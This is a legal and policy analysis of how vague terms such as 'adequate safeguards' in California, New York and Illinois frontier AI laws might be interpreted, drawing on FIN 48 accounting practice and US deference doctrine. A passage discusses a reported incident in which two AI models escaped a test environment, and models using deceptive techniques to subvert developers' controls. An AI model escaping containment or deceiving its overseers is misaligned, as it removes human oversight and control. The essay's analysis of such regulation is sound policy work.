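FASB is now using an exposure draft to address a question similar to the one that led to SAB 121's withdrawal. In August, Umesh (2026) reported in *FASB invites opinion on cash equivalents and digital asset draft rules* that FASB was seeking comments on how the existing definition of "cash equivalents" applies to stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value.

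Comments can change the outcome a good deal, as they did with FASB Interpretation 48 (FIN 48). It deals with tax benefits that the authorities may later reject, which companies often claim. Blouin and Robinson (2011), in *Academic research on FIN 48*, note that the existing standard did not cover how to report these benefits. Some companies recorded the full benefit as soon as they claimed it, while others recorded it only if they thought it had a good enough chance of surviving an audit.

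In July 2005 FASB proposed that a company could record a tax benefit only if it was "probable" that the claim would survive an audit. It would have to remove the benefit if the claim later became more likely than not to fail. A group of finance executives asked FASB to consider whether the threshold was too restrictive, according to Accounting Today's *FEI committees make uncertain tax suggestions*.

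A committee of academics (Skaife, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2007) worried instead that people would interpret two thresholds inconsistently, so it argued for a single one in *A Response to the FASB Exposure Draft*. The committee cited evidence that auditors attach similar probabilities to words like "probable", but that people who prepare or read accounts do not.

FASB gave up the word "probable" in November 2005 and replaced it with "more likely than not," which it defined as a likelihood above 50%, according to Lorman's *Accounting For Uncertain Tax Positions*. The final text appeared in mid-2006, about a year after the draft. Companies then asked for more time, and CFO, a magazine for finance executives, counted 236 letters by January 2007, but FASB did not change its date.

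### Turning "more likely than not" into an amount

Interpretation 48 has two steps. Suppose a company claims a deduction that would save it 100 in tax.

The company first decides whether its claim would more likely than not win on its legal merits alone if the dispute reached the highest court. RSM's *Accounting for Income Taxes*, a guide from an accounting firm, explains that the company must also assume that the tax authority will examine the claim and knows everything relevant. If the claim fails this test, the company records no tax benefit from it.

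If the answer is yes, the company works out how much to record. Few tax disputes reach the highest court, as FASB's own guidance notes in Deloitte's *Implementation Guidance and Illustrations*. Most end in a settlement, so a company with a good case may still expect to give up part of the money. Say it estimates the outcomes like this:

| Tax benefit the company keeps | Chance of this outcome | Chance of keeping at least this much |
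|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 25% |
| 75 | 20% | 45% |
| 50 | 20% | 65% |
| 25 | 20% | 85% |
| 0 | 15% | 100% |

The company records the largest amount that it has a better than 50% chance of keeping. It has a 65% chance of keeping at least 50 but only a 45% chance of keeping 75 or more, so it records 50 and treats the other 50 as money it may have to pay.

The amount depends heavily on the method. FASB's 2005 draft called for the single most likely amount, which is 100 in this example, although the company has only a one-in-four chance of keeping it all. The average of the outcomes is 55.

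A company must also decide what counts as one claim, a choice accountants call the unit of account. In one of FASB's examples, a company claims a $1 million research credit, split equally among four projects. It expects to keep about $200,000 for each of three projects and $50,000 for the fourth, or $650,000 in total. But the fourth project fails the legal test when the company judges it separately, so the company records $600,000.

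FASB set the threshold, but management still estimates the chances in the table, and a different manager might have put 30% in the top row. Skaife and colleagues also cite experiments in which stricter wording did not always make tax professionals less aggressive. FASB did close off one easy way to cheat by requiring a company that has judged a claim too weak to have new information before it reverses that judgment, as Lorman reports. The Financial Accounting Foundation (2012), FASB's parent, later reviewed the interpretation and concluded that it had achieved its purpose, although some of the people consulted thought it could be better.

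### A two-step test for "adequate safeguards"

A regulator could easily apply part of the same method to "adequate safeguards". Someone would have to choose the unit of account, and the best choice is probably one route to severe harm at a time, such as criminals using a model to automate cyberattacks. If the regulator judged the model as a whole, strong protection against biological weapons could hide weak protection against hacking. If it judged each safeguard separately, it would miss the benefit of combining them.

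The developer would first have to show that each safeguard deserves to count, just as a taxpayer must justify a claimed benefit. A safeguard without good evidence would not count. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, doubt about the model's autonomy would therefore have counted against OpenAI.

The full-knowledge assumption would need more thought. A reviewer should clearly see every test result, but it is less clear whether the developer must also assume that attackers know every weakness its testers have found. Under that strict rule, OpenAI could not have relied on the argument that jailbreaks are hard to discover, though it could still have relied on account monitoring if it had tested that.

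Next the developer would measure how much protection the safeguards provide, and here the 50% threshold has to go. A company that overestimates a tax benefit pays the tax later, usually with interest. Nobody would call safeguards adequate if they had a 51% chance of preventing thousands of deaths. Suppose that testing a monitor supports these conclusions:

| Share of dangerous requests the monitor blocks | Confidence in that conclusion |
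|---|---|
| At least 99% | 40% |
| At least 95% | 75% |
| At least 90% | 96% |

Under FASB's threshold, the developer could claim that the monitor blocks 95% of dangerous requests. If the regulator demanded 95% confidence, the developer could claim only 90%.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be much harder to defend than tax estimates. A company can look at past settlements and court decisions, while a developer mostly has tests, whose results depend on who runs them. A high blocking rate is also weak evidence of protection against an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak and can reuse it. An early version of the test might work better if it measured how many hours independent experts need to break the safeguards. The rule against reassessing old evidence could apply from the start, so that a developer could not downgrade a model's risk level without new results.

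The hardest part is setting the threshold for "adequate". FASB didn't have to do this in Interpretation 48, because it tells a company how much of a tax benefit it may report, without judging how much is enough. Once the developer has established that its monitor blocks 90% of dangerous requests, or holds out for 200 hours, somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough to release the model. That decision is closer to the NRC's choice of a threshold of one in 100,000 than to anything in accounting, and a body of technical experts would have no special claim to make it alone.

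## How much weight do US courts give to official guidance?

If a regulator published guidance setting a threshold for "adequate", a developer accused of falling short could still ask a US judge to reject the regulator's reading. The judge's answer would depend partly on whether the word appears in a statute, in a regulation that an agency wrote under the statute, or in the developer's own safety framework.

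Federal courts used to defer to agencies often and now do so much less. A court defers when it accepts an agency's reading because the agency gave it, even though the judge might have read the words differently.

### A word in a statute

Under the *Chevron* precedent, set in 1984, federal judges interpreting an unclear statute first asked whether Congress had answered the question. If it hadn't, they had to accept any "permissible" answer from the agency in charge, even if the agency had changed its answer over time. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies operate, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". The majority reasoned that a statute has one best meaning, so a merely permissible reading isn't enough.

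An agency's view can still persuade a court. The Supreme Court kept the approach of *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024). Under *Skidmore*, a judge gives an agency's reading more weight if the agency studied the question thoroughly, reasoned well and has been consistent. A reading is especially useful if it dates from around the time of the statute or rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Guidance on jailbreak testing could therefore sway a judge unfamiliar with jailbreaks, but the judge could also disagree with it.

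Congress can give an agency more power than this by delegating the definition of a term. In one of the Supreme Court's examples, companies must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". The NRC decides what counts as such a hazard, and a court checks that the agency stayed within its authority and had reasons for its choice. Congress can also delegate less explicitly, by directing an agency to regulate where this is "appropriate" or "reasonable".

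A vague word in a statute can give an agency more discretion, provided the legislature left it to the agency to apply. For example, a statute that let a regulator require "appropriate" safeguards would give the regulator room to choose them. A developer doesn't give a regulator that power by promising "appropriate" safeguards in its own framework.

In January 2026 a Justice Department attorney said that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes since *Loper Bright* (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The department defends agencies in court, so it has an interest in that account. But in September 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an Energy Department rule on how electric vehicles count towards fuel economy standards, and cited *Loper Bright* repeatedly, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025),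 an advocacy group critical of deference.

It is less clear what judges should do when an agency applies a broad word to particular facts. In *Seven County* (2025), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts must be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes scientific or predictive judgments, including about what counts as "significant or feasible". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court to Revisit Stinson Deference* (2026) cites this as a sign that the justices had little interest in ending deference more broadly.

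A 2026 case about gas appliances may limit this. The Energy Department had set efficiency standards for home furnaces and commercial water heaters. Opponents argued that a lower court had deferred to the department on a legal question merely because the department had applied the statute to undisputed facts. In June the Supreme Court set aside the lower court's judgment after the government conceded an error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*. The justices did not answer the legal question, but the Americans for Prosperity Foundation expects the lower court to face it when reconsidering the case (*SCOTUS's GVR in American Gas*, 2026).

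Most disputes over "adequate" would involve both factual and legal questions. A regulator could expect courts to defer to it on whether a monitor blocks 95% of dangerous requests, because that is a factual question. But whether 95% is "adequate" is partly a legal question, and the regulator would have an incentive to describe it as factual.

### A word in a regulation

Agencies do better when they interpret their own regulations, although the conditions are strict. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the claim of James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran whose backdated disability benefits depended on the meaning of "relevant" records in a regulation. The Court kept this form of deference and set out what a judge must establish before giving it:

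1. **The regulation is genuinely ambiguous.** The judge must first try to resolve the doubt from its text, structure, history and purpose. In Kisor's case, the lower court had given up too early, after finding neither side's reading unreasonable.
2. **The agency's reading is reasonable.** It has to fall within the range of meanings that remain open after that work.
3. **The reading is the agency's official position.** A staff memorandum published in the government's official journal may qualify, but a mid-level official's speech doesn't.
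4. **The question draws on the agency's expertise.** Judges need less help with, say, the award of attorney's fees.
5. **The reading reflects fair and considered judgment.** A court should not defer to a position that the agency adopted because it was convenient in a lawsuit, or to a new reading that unfairly surprises the companies it affects.

If a reading fails one of these conditions, the agency can still try to persuade the court.

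The third condition affects the kinds of guidance that nuclear and accounting regulators use. The Court cited a case involving Exelon, a nuclear operator, in which an appeals court refused to defer because the agency itself had said its regulatory guides were not authoritative. SEC staff bulletins carry a notice that they lack the Commission's official approval, which would presumably raise the same problem.

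An agency can't get deference by copying a vague word from the statute into a regulation and then interpreting the copy. To get deference on its reading of "adequate", for example, a regulator must first write a regulation that adds detail to the statute's wording.

The justices disagreed about how much of the doctrine was left. Justice Gorsuch, who wanted to abolish it, called it a "paper tiger". Chief Justice Roberts thought courts would usually reach the same result by asking whether the agency's reading was persuasive.

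A pending criminal case may show how far this kind of deference extends. The US Sentencing Commission publishes sentencing guidelines and commentary that explains them. Under *Stinson*, a 1993 precedent, courts must follow the commentary unless it is inconsistent with the guideline (*SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines*, 2026). Kendrick Beaird received a stricter guideline range because his gun had a "large capacity magazine", which the commentary defines as one that holds more than 15 rounds. He argues that "large" means larger than the industry standard, and that his 17-round magazine is ordinary.

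The U.S. government (2026) supports setting aside the judgment against Beaird but argues that courts must still often defer to the commentary. At the October argument, the justices seemed skeptical about ending deference, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reported that Gorsuch worried a ruling for deference could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent decisions. The Supreme Court's docket for *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025) listed no decision by early December 2026. In this case, an expert body has put a number on a vague adjective, as many people want somebody to do for "adequate".

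### A word in a developer's framework

None of these doctrines fits a safety framework well. In *Kisor*, the justices presumed that when Congress gives an agency power to make rules, it also wants the agency to resolve ambiguities in them. California's legislature required OpenAI to write and follow a framework, but didn't give it power to make law. A regulator couldn't claim *Kisor* deference for its reading of the framework either, because it didn't write the text. At most, a court would probably treat the regulator's view as persuasive, as under *Skidmore*.

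Even if a court treated a developer like an agency, OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex would have trouble meeting the conditions. The dispute was mostly about the wording of a table, so OpenAI's technical expertise doesn't help much. OpenAI also published the note alongside the product whose release depended on it. In OpenAI's favor, it published the note before the Midas Project accused it of anything, so it didn't invent the position for a lawsuit.

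The court would have only the ordinary methods of reading a legal text, and these can favor different sides. In contract disputes, judges often resolve remaining doubt against whoever drafted the words, which would hurt the developer. But judges are wary of letting the state punish someone based on unclear language, which would help the developer. A legislature could avoid the problem by defining "adequate" for every framework, or by letting an agency define it.

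### When guidance needs public comment

To create a binding rule, a federal agency usually has to go through notice and comment, which means publishing a proposal, inviting the public to respond and considering the responses before issuing a final version. Congress exempted interpretive rules, which tell the public how an agency understands existing law. In a part of *Kisor* that only four justices joined, Justice Kagan wrote that an interpretive rule can never be the basis for an enforcement action. The agency has to show that a company broke the underlying law.

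A court can strike down guidance that creates a new duty, or that officials apply as if it did, if the agency skipped notice and comment. Interpretations are exempt from that procedure. But the procedure would be pointless if an agency could announce that developers must test their safeguards for 200 hours, punish everyone who stopped at 199, and call this an interpretation. Critics of the SEC staff's crypto bulletin, SAB 121, objected to it on similar grounds.

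An agency that wants deference should present its reading as official and firm, but it should leave companies free to take another view if it wants to stay within the exemption. The SEC's notice on its staff bulletins helps the agency stay within the exemption but weakens any claim to deference.

Companies often follow guidance even when they are free to ignore it. To find out why, Parrillo interviewed 135 people across eight areas of regulation for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, including agency officials, industry lawyers, executives and people from advocacy groups. Parrillo (2018) testified to Congress that he had concentrated on documents that were supposed to be nonbinding. He wrote on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, that complaints about guidance being binding in practice often had a basis in fact.

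The pressure to follow guidance comes largely from how regulation works, even when agencies don't intend it. A company that needs approval for a product can't risk a long argument with the officials who grant it. A company that officials inspect repeatedly wants to stay on good terms with them. Others comply because an enforcement case would be ruinously expensive even if they won. Many companies employ compliance staff whose job is to take guidance seriously. Officials find it hard to make exceptions because each one takes time to justify and encourages other companies to ask for the same treatment.

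Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, contrasts Parrillo's in-depth interviews with statistical surveys. Such interviews are good for finding out how the pressure works but can't show how common it is.

Guidance on what "adequate" means would probably have less practical force in California than NRC guides or SEC staff bulletins do, because developers can release a model without approval and SB 53's fines are small for the largest developers. Developers might still follow the guidance to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

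### California's stricter rule

The frontier AI laws now in force are state laws, and state courts apply their own rules to state agencies. California's rules on deference are similar to the federal ones, but its rules on guidance are much stricter.

The main case on deference is the California Supreme Court's *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1998), which concerned a tax refund and the opinions of a tax board's lawyers. In a passage quoted in *Western States Petroleum etc. v. State Bd. of Equalization*, the court distinguished two kinds of agency text. Regulations that an agency makes under lawmaking power delegated by the legislature are a form of law. Any other agency text is the agency's opinion about what the law means, and a court forms its own view, giving that opinion whatever weight the circumstances justify.

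Stanley Mosk, a California Supreme Court justice, added in a separate opinion that the legislature may delegate interpretive power by giving an agency open-ended language to apply. "Adequate" might qualify, but only if the legislature had authorized an agency to apply it. A regulation is still void if it changes the statute or enlarges its scope, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *OAL Review for 6 APA Standards* (2023).

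For decades, California courts were unusually deferential to the state's Public Utilities Commission. The California Supreme Court ended that exception in August 2025 in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com*, a challenge to the commission's decision to cut the price that utilities pay for power generated by their customers. The court unanimously rejected the special standard, and judges must now apply the ordinary one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Dials Back Deference* (2025). Justice Kruger wrote that an agency's interpretation is "one among several tools available to the court", as Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects “Uniquely Deferential” Standard For Review Of Decisions* (2025) reports. An AI regulator is unlikely to get special deference that a long-established technical agency has just lost.

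California has a stricter rule for "underground regulations", which are general rules that an agency applies without having adopted them through the required public procedure. In *Tidewater Marine Western, Inc. v. Bradshaw* (1996), two maritime companies challenged a labor agency's written policies on how wage rules applied. The California Supreme Court held that the policies were regulations and were void because the agency had not adopted them through that procedure, but it let the agency go on enforcing the wage rules themselves.

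This rule applies even to reasonable interpretations. Ten years later, in *Morning Star v. SBE*, the California Supreme Court considered an agency's view that every corporation in the state uses, generates or stores hazardous materials, or conducts activities related to them, and so owed a fee. The court found this view reasonable but still required a formal regulation, because it was not the "only legally tenable" one. The California Court of Appeal confirmed in *Cal. Grocers Assn. v. Dept. Alcoholic Beverage Control* that even a correct reading can be void if the agency skipped the procedure. Agencies can skip it when they only repeat the law's plain language.

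Federal law lets agencies issue interpretive rules without notice and comment, but California law generally doesn't. California's attorney general would therefore take a legal risk by issuing SEC-style bulletins without that process. Even a bulletin as modest as SAB 99, the SEC staff's guidance on materiality, would probably be void if it interpreted "adequate", because that word has more than one tenable reading.

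### New York's distinction

In New York, the weight courts give an agency's reading of a statute depends on what kind of question the agency answered. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, had to decide how much a car accident victim could recover from no-fault insurance after losing more than $1,000 a month in earnings. The court refused to defer to the state insurance superintendent's reading of the formula because it thought his reading contradicted the statute. Judge Gabrielli dissented because he didn't find the wording that clear, and he would have upheld the reading of the official in charge of a complicated insurance law.

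New York's highest court restated the general rule in *Matter of Jun Wang v James*. Courts defer when a question requires knowledge of "underlying operational practices" or an evaluation of factual data, but they have little reason to defer when the question is one of "pure statutory reading and analysis". The dissent in *Kurcsics* shows that judges can disagree about which kind of question a case presents.

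This distinction fits AI disputes fairly well. The number of hours of testing needed to find most jailbreaks is a technical question. But if the disputed table from OpenAI's framework were part of a New York statute, a court would probably decide for itself whether the safeguard required one capability or two.

### One reading of "adequate" in six settings

In this example, a regulator reads "adequate" to mean that outside experts have attacked a model's safeguards for 200 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A developer has released its model after its own staff tested it for 150 hours and found nothing. The federal rows below are hypothetical.

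| Where the regulator's reading appears | What a court would probably do |
|---|---|
| Federal guidance on a statute that uses "adequate" without delegating its definition | Interpret the word itself. It may agree that "adequate" requires serious testing, but it can't easily get 200 hours or outside experts from the word alone. |
| A federal regulation, issued after public comment under a statute that lets the agency define "adequate" | Check the agency's authority and reasons. If the agency explained its choices, the developer loses. |
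| Federal guidance on a regulation that requires "extended expert testing" | Apply the *Kisor* conditions. "Extended" is ambiguous and the agency has relevant expertise, but the developer has a good defense if the guidance appeared after the release. |
| A regulator's statement about a promise of "adequate" safeguards in the developer's framework | Read the framework itself and treat the regulator's view as persuasive at most. |
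| A general bulletin from California's attorney general | Treat the bulletin as void and interpret the law without it. |
| A New York regulation, issued by an agency with power to do so | Probably accept 200 hours as a technical judgment, but decide for itself whether the statute allows a requirement for outside experts. |

The result in the third row would change if the regulation merely repeated "adequate" from the statute. The agency could not then claim deference, and the court would follow its guidance only if it found the reasoning persuasive, as in the first row.

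The California developer could get the bulletin thrown out and still lose the case. As in *Tidewater*, the attorney general could enforce the underlying law, and a judge might decide, even without the 200-hour rule, that 150 hours of testing by the company's own staff was inadequate.

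## Who can interpret the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois?

California courts treat a regulation as law if the legislature gave an agency the power to make it. No California agency has that power over the content of AI safety frameworks. New York has given a new state office something close to that power. The office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026. Illinois relies partly on auditors.

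### California created a duty without an interpreter

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities and the risks of using its models internally.

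For the fourth subject, a developer must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and must then do what it described. SB 53 doesn't separately require the mitigations to be adequate. Shortly before the bill became law, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only made developers explain whether and how they manage the risks.

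The legislature did define "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, so a developer can't assume that its own definitions satisfy the law. But the legal definition also leaves open how likely a risk must be to count as "material" and how much human oversight counts as "meaningful".

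SB 53 splits the work of applying all this among three parts of the state government:

- **The attorney general** is the only official who can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. SB 53 gives him no power to write regulations.
- **The Office of Emergency Services**, the state's disaster agency, receives reports of safety incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. It may adopt regulations for one purpose, which is to designate federal rules or guidance that a developer can follow instead of California's incident-reporting requirements.
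- **The Department of Technology** must report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It recommends changes and can't make them.

The Office of Emergency Services has a narrow power that is the closest thing in SB 53 to an authority to issue binding interpretations. If the office designates a federal document and a developer declares that it will follow it, the law treats the developer as complying with California's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal ones. This safe harbor is in the statute, so it also binds the attorney general and the courts. The legislature could also have let an agency designate guidance that developers could follow to show that their safeguards were adequate, but it didn't.

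An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the law could keep up with the technology, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. With this power, the attorney general could have decided which companies the law covers, but not what those companies' promises mean. Legislators removed it in response to opponents' concerns and gave the Department of Technology its advisory role instead. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

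### What a sincere misreading costs

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a developer is following its framework. It makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but far-fetched reading of the framework isn't protected.

The good-faith exception covers only statements. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation, and SB 53 has no such exception for it. If a court decided that the Midas Project had been right about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could probably avoid a penalty for having said that it complied, since its reading had some support in the text. It would still be liable for releasing the model without the safeguards, because a judge ruling on compliance would have to choose the correct reading rather than accept any reasonable one. The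 ambiguity might lower the penalty, but SB 53 gives a developer no right to rely on its own interpretation.

The attorney general can also challenge promises that are too vague to enforce, because he can sue a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". If a framework said only that the company runs appropriate tests and applies appropriate safeguards, he could argue that it doesn't describe an approach at all. The legislature told courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help him. But the law doesn't say how detailed the description has to be, and a judge might not want to set that standard in a penalty case.

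The attorney general can act only after he finds out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That seems fair. SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation to him, and he may learn more from a few good tips than from many published frameworks. But a term still gets an official reading only if somebody happens to complain about it.

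### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Ambiguous terms in SB 53 also cause problems outside the frameworks. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. It is hard to tell whether the July 2026 break-in, in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test, meets that definition.

Without a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, an event like this counts only under the last part of the definition. That part covers a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

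Each element is open to argument. Breaking out of a closed environment subverts a control, but it may not involve deceiving anyone. The models were taking a test, though presumably not one designed to see whether they would escape. A company could argue that the episode exposed a badly built test environment rather than a greater risk of catastrophe. A compliance lawyer would have 15 days to work this out, and no California agency has the power to define the terms.

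California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration apparently had doubts too. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, Newsom asked officials to study a definition wide enough to include the recent cases of developers losing control of their models. He would have had less reason to ask if the existing definition had clearly covered those cases.

### New York's office can write regulations

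New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Much of the final text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, but some differences affect who interprets it. In California, a framework describes how a developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. The states also differ in who interprets the word "reasonable". Developers in both must send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months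 or on "another reasonable schedule". The developer specifies that schedule in California, but in New York the state has to agree to it.

The bigger difference is section 1429, which creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the regulator of banks and insurers, and authorizes it to "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks.

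The office could therefore say what "in detail" means. It might, for example, require a framework to state the following for each safeguard:

- which capabilities trigger it, and whether one is enough or the model must have all of them
- what evidence the company needs before it concludes that a capability is absent
- who makes that decision, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive

OpenAI could have satisfied this rule with either reading of its disputed table, but it would have had to say publicly which one it meant before launching GPT-5.3-Codex.

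The office probably could not go further and require, say, 200 hours of outside testing before a developer calls its safeguards adequate. The RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires developers to describe how they review adequacy and to comply with their own frameworks. A developer would argue that a minimum number of hours is a new duty, and that the examples in section 1429 all concern information. The office would reply that its power to implement the act covers every provision, including the one on adequacy. A New York court would treat this as a question of law, and the developer probably has the better argument.

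Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, and says the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity for almost a decade. Its rulemaking power is broader than anything in California, but its enforcement power is more limited. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct a false one, and can collect unpaid fees. Only the state attorney general can seek the large penalties, including those for breaking a framework.

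New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three violations could cost a developer up to $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. Neither law explains what counts as one violation. If a company releases three models without a safeguard its framework promised, that could count as one violation or three. New York's office could try to settle this by regulation, but in California the question would go straight to a judge.

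The RAISE Act divides this work between the office and the attorney general without requiring them to agree on a reading, which makes a reliable answer harder to get. A valid regulation from the office would bind developers, and the attorney general would have to work with it. But if the office only answered a company's question informally or published a page of frequently asked questions, she could still sue on a different reading.

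A large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles registration more than the licensing that gives nuclear regulators their leverage. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the act doesn't let the office reject a company for having an unsafe model. The fee protects the office, as FASB's fee protects FASB, because developers can't withhold it.

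The office is still getting started. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first appointment on September 21. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reported that developers could register from November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026).

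The office does not appear to have proposed any regulations on what frameworks must contain. New York agencies normally have to take public comments before they adopt a rule, so on January 1 developers will almost certainly be deciding for themselves how much information "in detail" requires.

### Auditors as interpreters

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 and requires annual audits against "generally accepted" standards. The auditors will have to interpret a company's promises to check whether it kept them.

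Accountants know what "generally accepted" means because the SEC has recognized the standards of one board. AI has no such board, so an auditor must work out which practices the field accepts, and the companies being audited make up a large part of that field. If the other leading developers followed OpenAI in using command-line benchmarks as proxy evidence that a model lacks autonomy, an auditor might call the practice generally accepted, even if outside experts strongly objected.

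Accounting also has separate standards for preparing accounts and for auditing them, and AI auditors need both kinds. An auditor could inspect logs, interview staff and rerun tests to a high professional standard and still have no basis for saying whether a safeguard depends on one capability or two.

A court would ordinarily treat an auditor's reading as evidence and remain free to reject it. But a critical audit would help the state decide what to investigate, and a favorable one would help a developer argue that it had acted reasonably. A developer that can choose its auditor therefore has a motive to look for one who reads its framework generously. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in 2026, a company could also rely on the same doubtful reading several times before a yearly audit arrived.

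California nearly created a public body to set standards for auditors. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have established a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write the minimum standards for compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the commission would develop and publish standards and procedures at a time when industry, federal policymakers and other states increasingly supported independent evaluation of advanced AI. The Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, objected to the bill. Legislators removed the commission on August 24, 2026, and Newsom signed the rest of the bill in September.

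The signed act keeps the independent verification organizations, private bodies the state designates to assess AI systems for safety and risk. Newsom's executive order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for designation. According to the order, these organizations review models and make recommendations. The order also calls for officials to study whether large developers should have to host them onsite, so the signed act evidently doesn't require that.

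California thus kept the power to choose the verifiers but gave up the commission that would have set the standards they verify against. The agency might recover some control over those standards by accepting only applicants that publish them and explain how they read unclear terms. Two approved organizations could still publish different standards, and a developer could hire whichever one suited it.

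Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and it sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. These standards make auditors less likely to favor a client, but an impartial auditor can still misread a table.

The registry may also have little to do with safety frameworks at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described an early version that set minimum standards for audits under any state statute. SB 53 no longer requires an audit, so registered auditors would examine frameworks only if developers volunteered or the legislature restored the requirement. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers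 were still learning what AI evaluators do and what could go wrong with mandatory audits.

### Should the state write the standard itself?

In the September order, Newsom asked officials to consider having an independent party verify every framework "pursuant to standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". A private assessor would have decided whether the standards that it or another assessor applied were adequate.

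Two months later, the main proposal in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 18, 2026) was instead that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent assessors would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

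The Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The experts included Gillian Hadfield, who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI chose the word "sufficient" in its framework, and a regulator has no special authority over its meaning. If a state set a baseline standard, disputes would be about the state's wording instead, and the legislature could let an agency define "sufficient" by regulation. The standard would still have vague terms, since someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency, but a public body would be responsible for them.

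None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators would have to give the job to a particular agency, less than a year after they deleted a commission meant to do much the same job. The same business groups will presumably object again.

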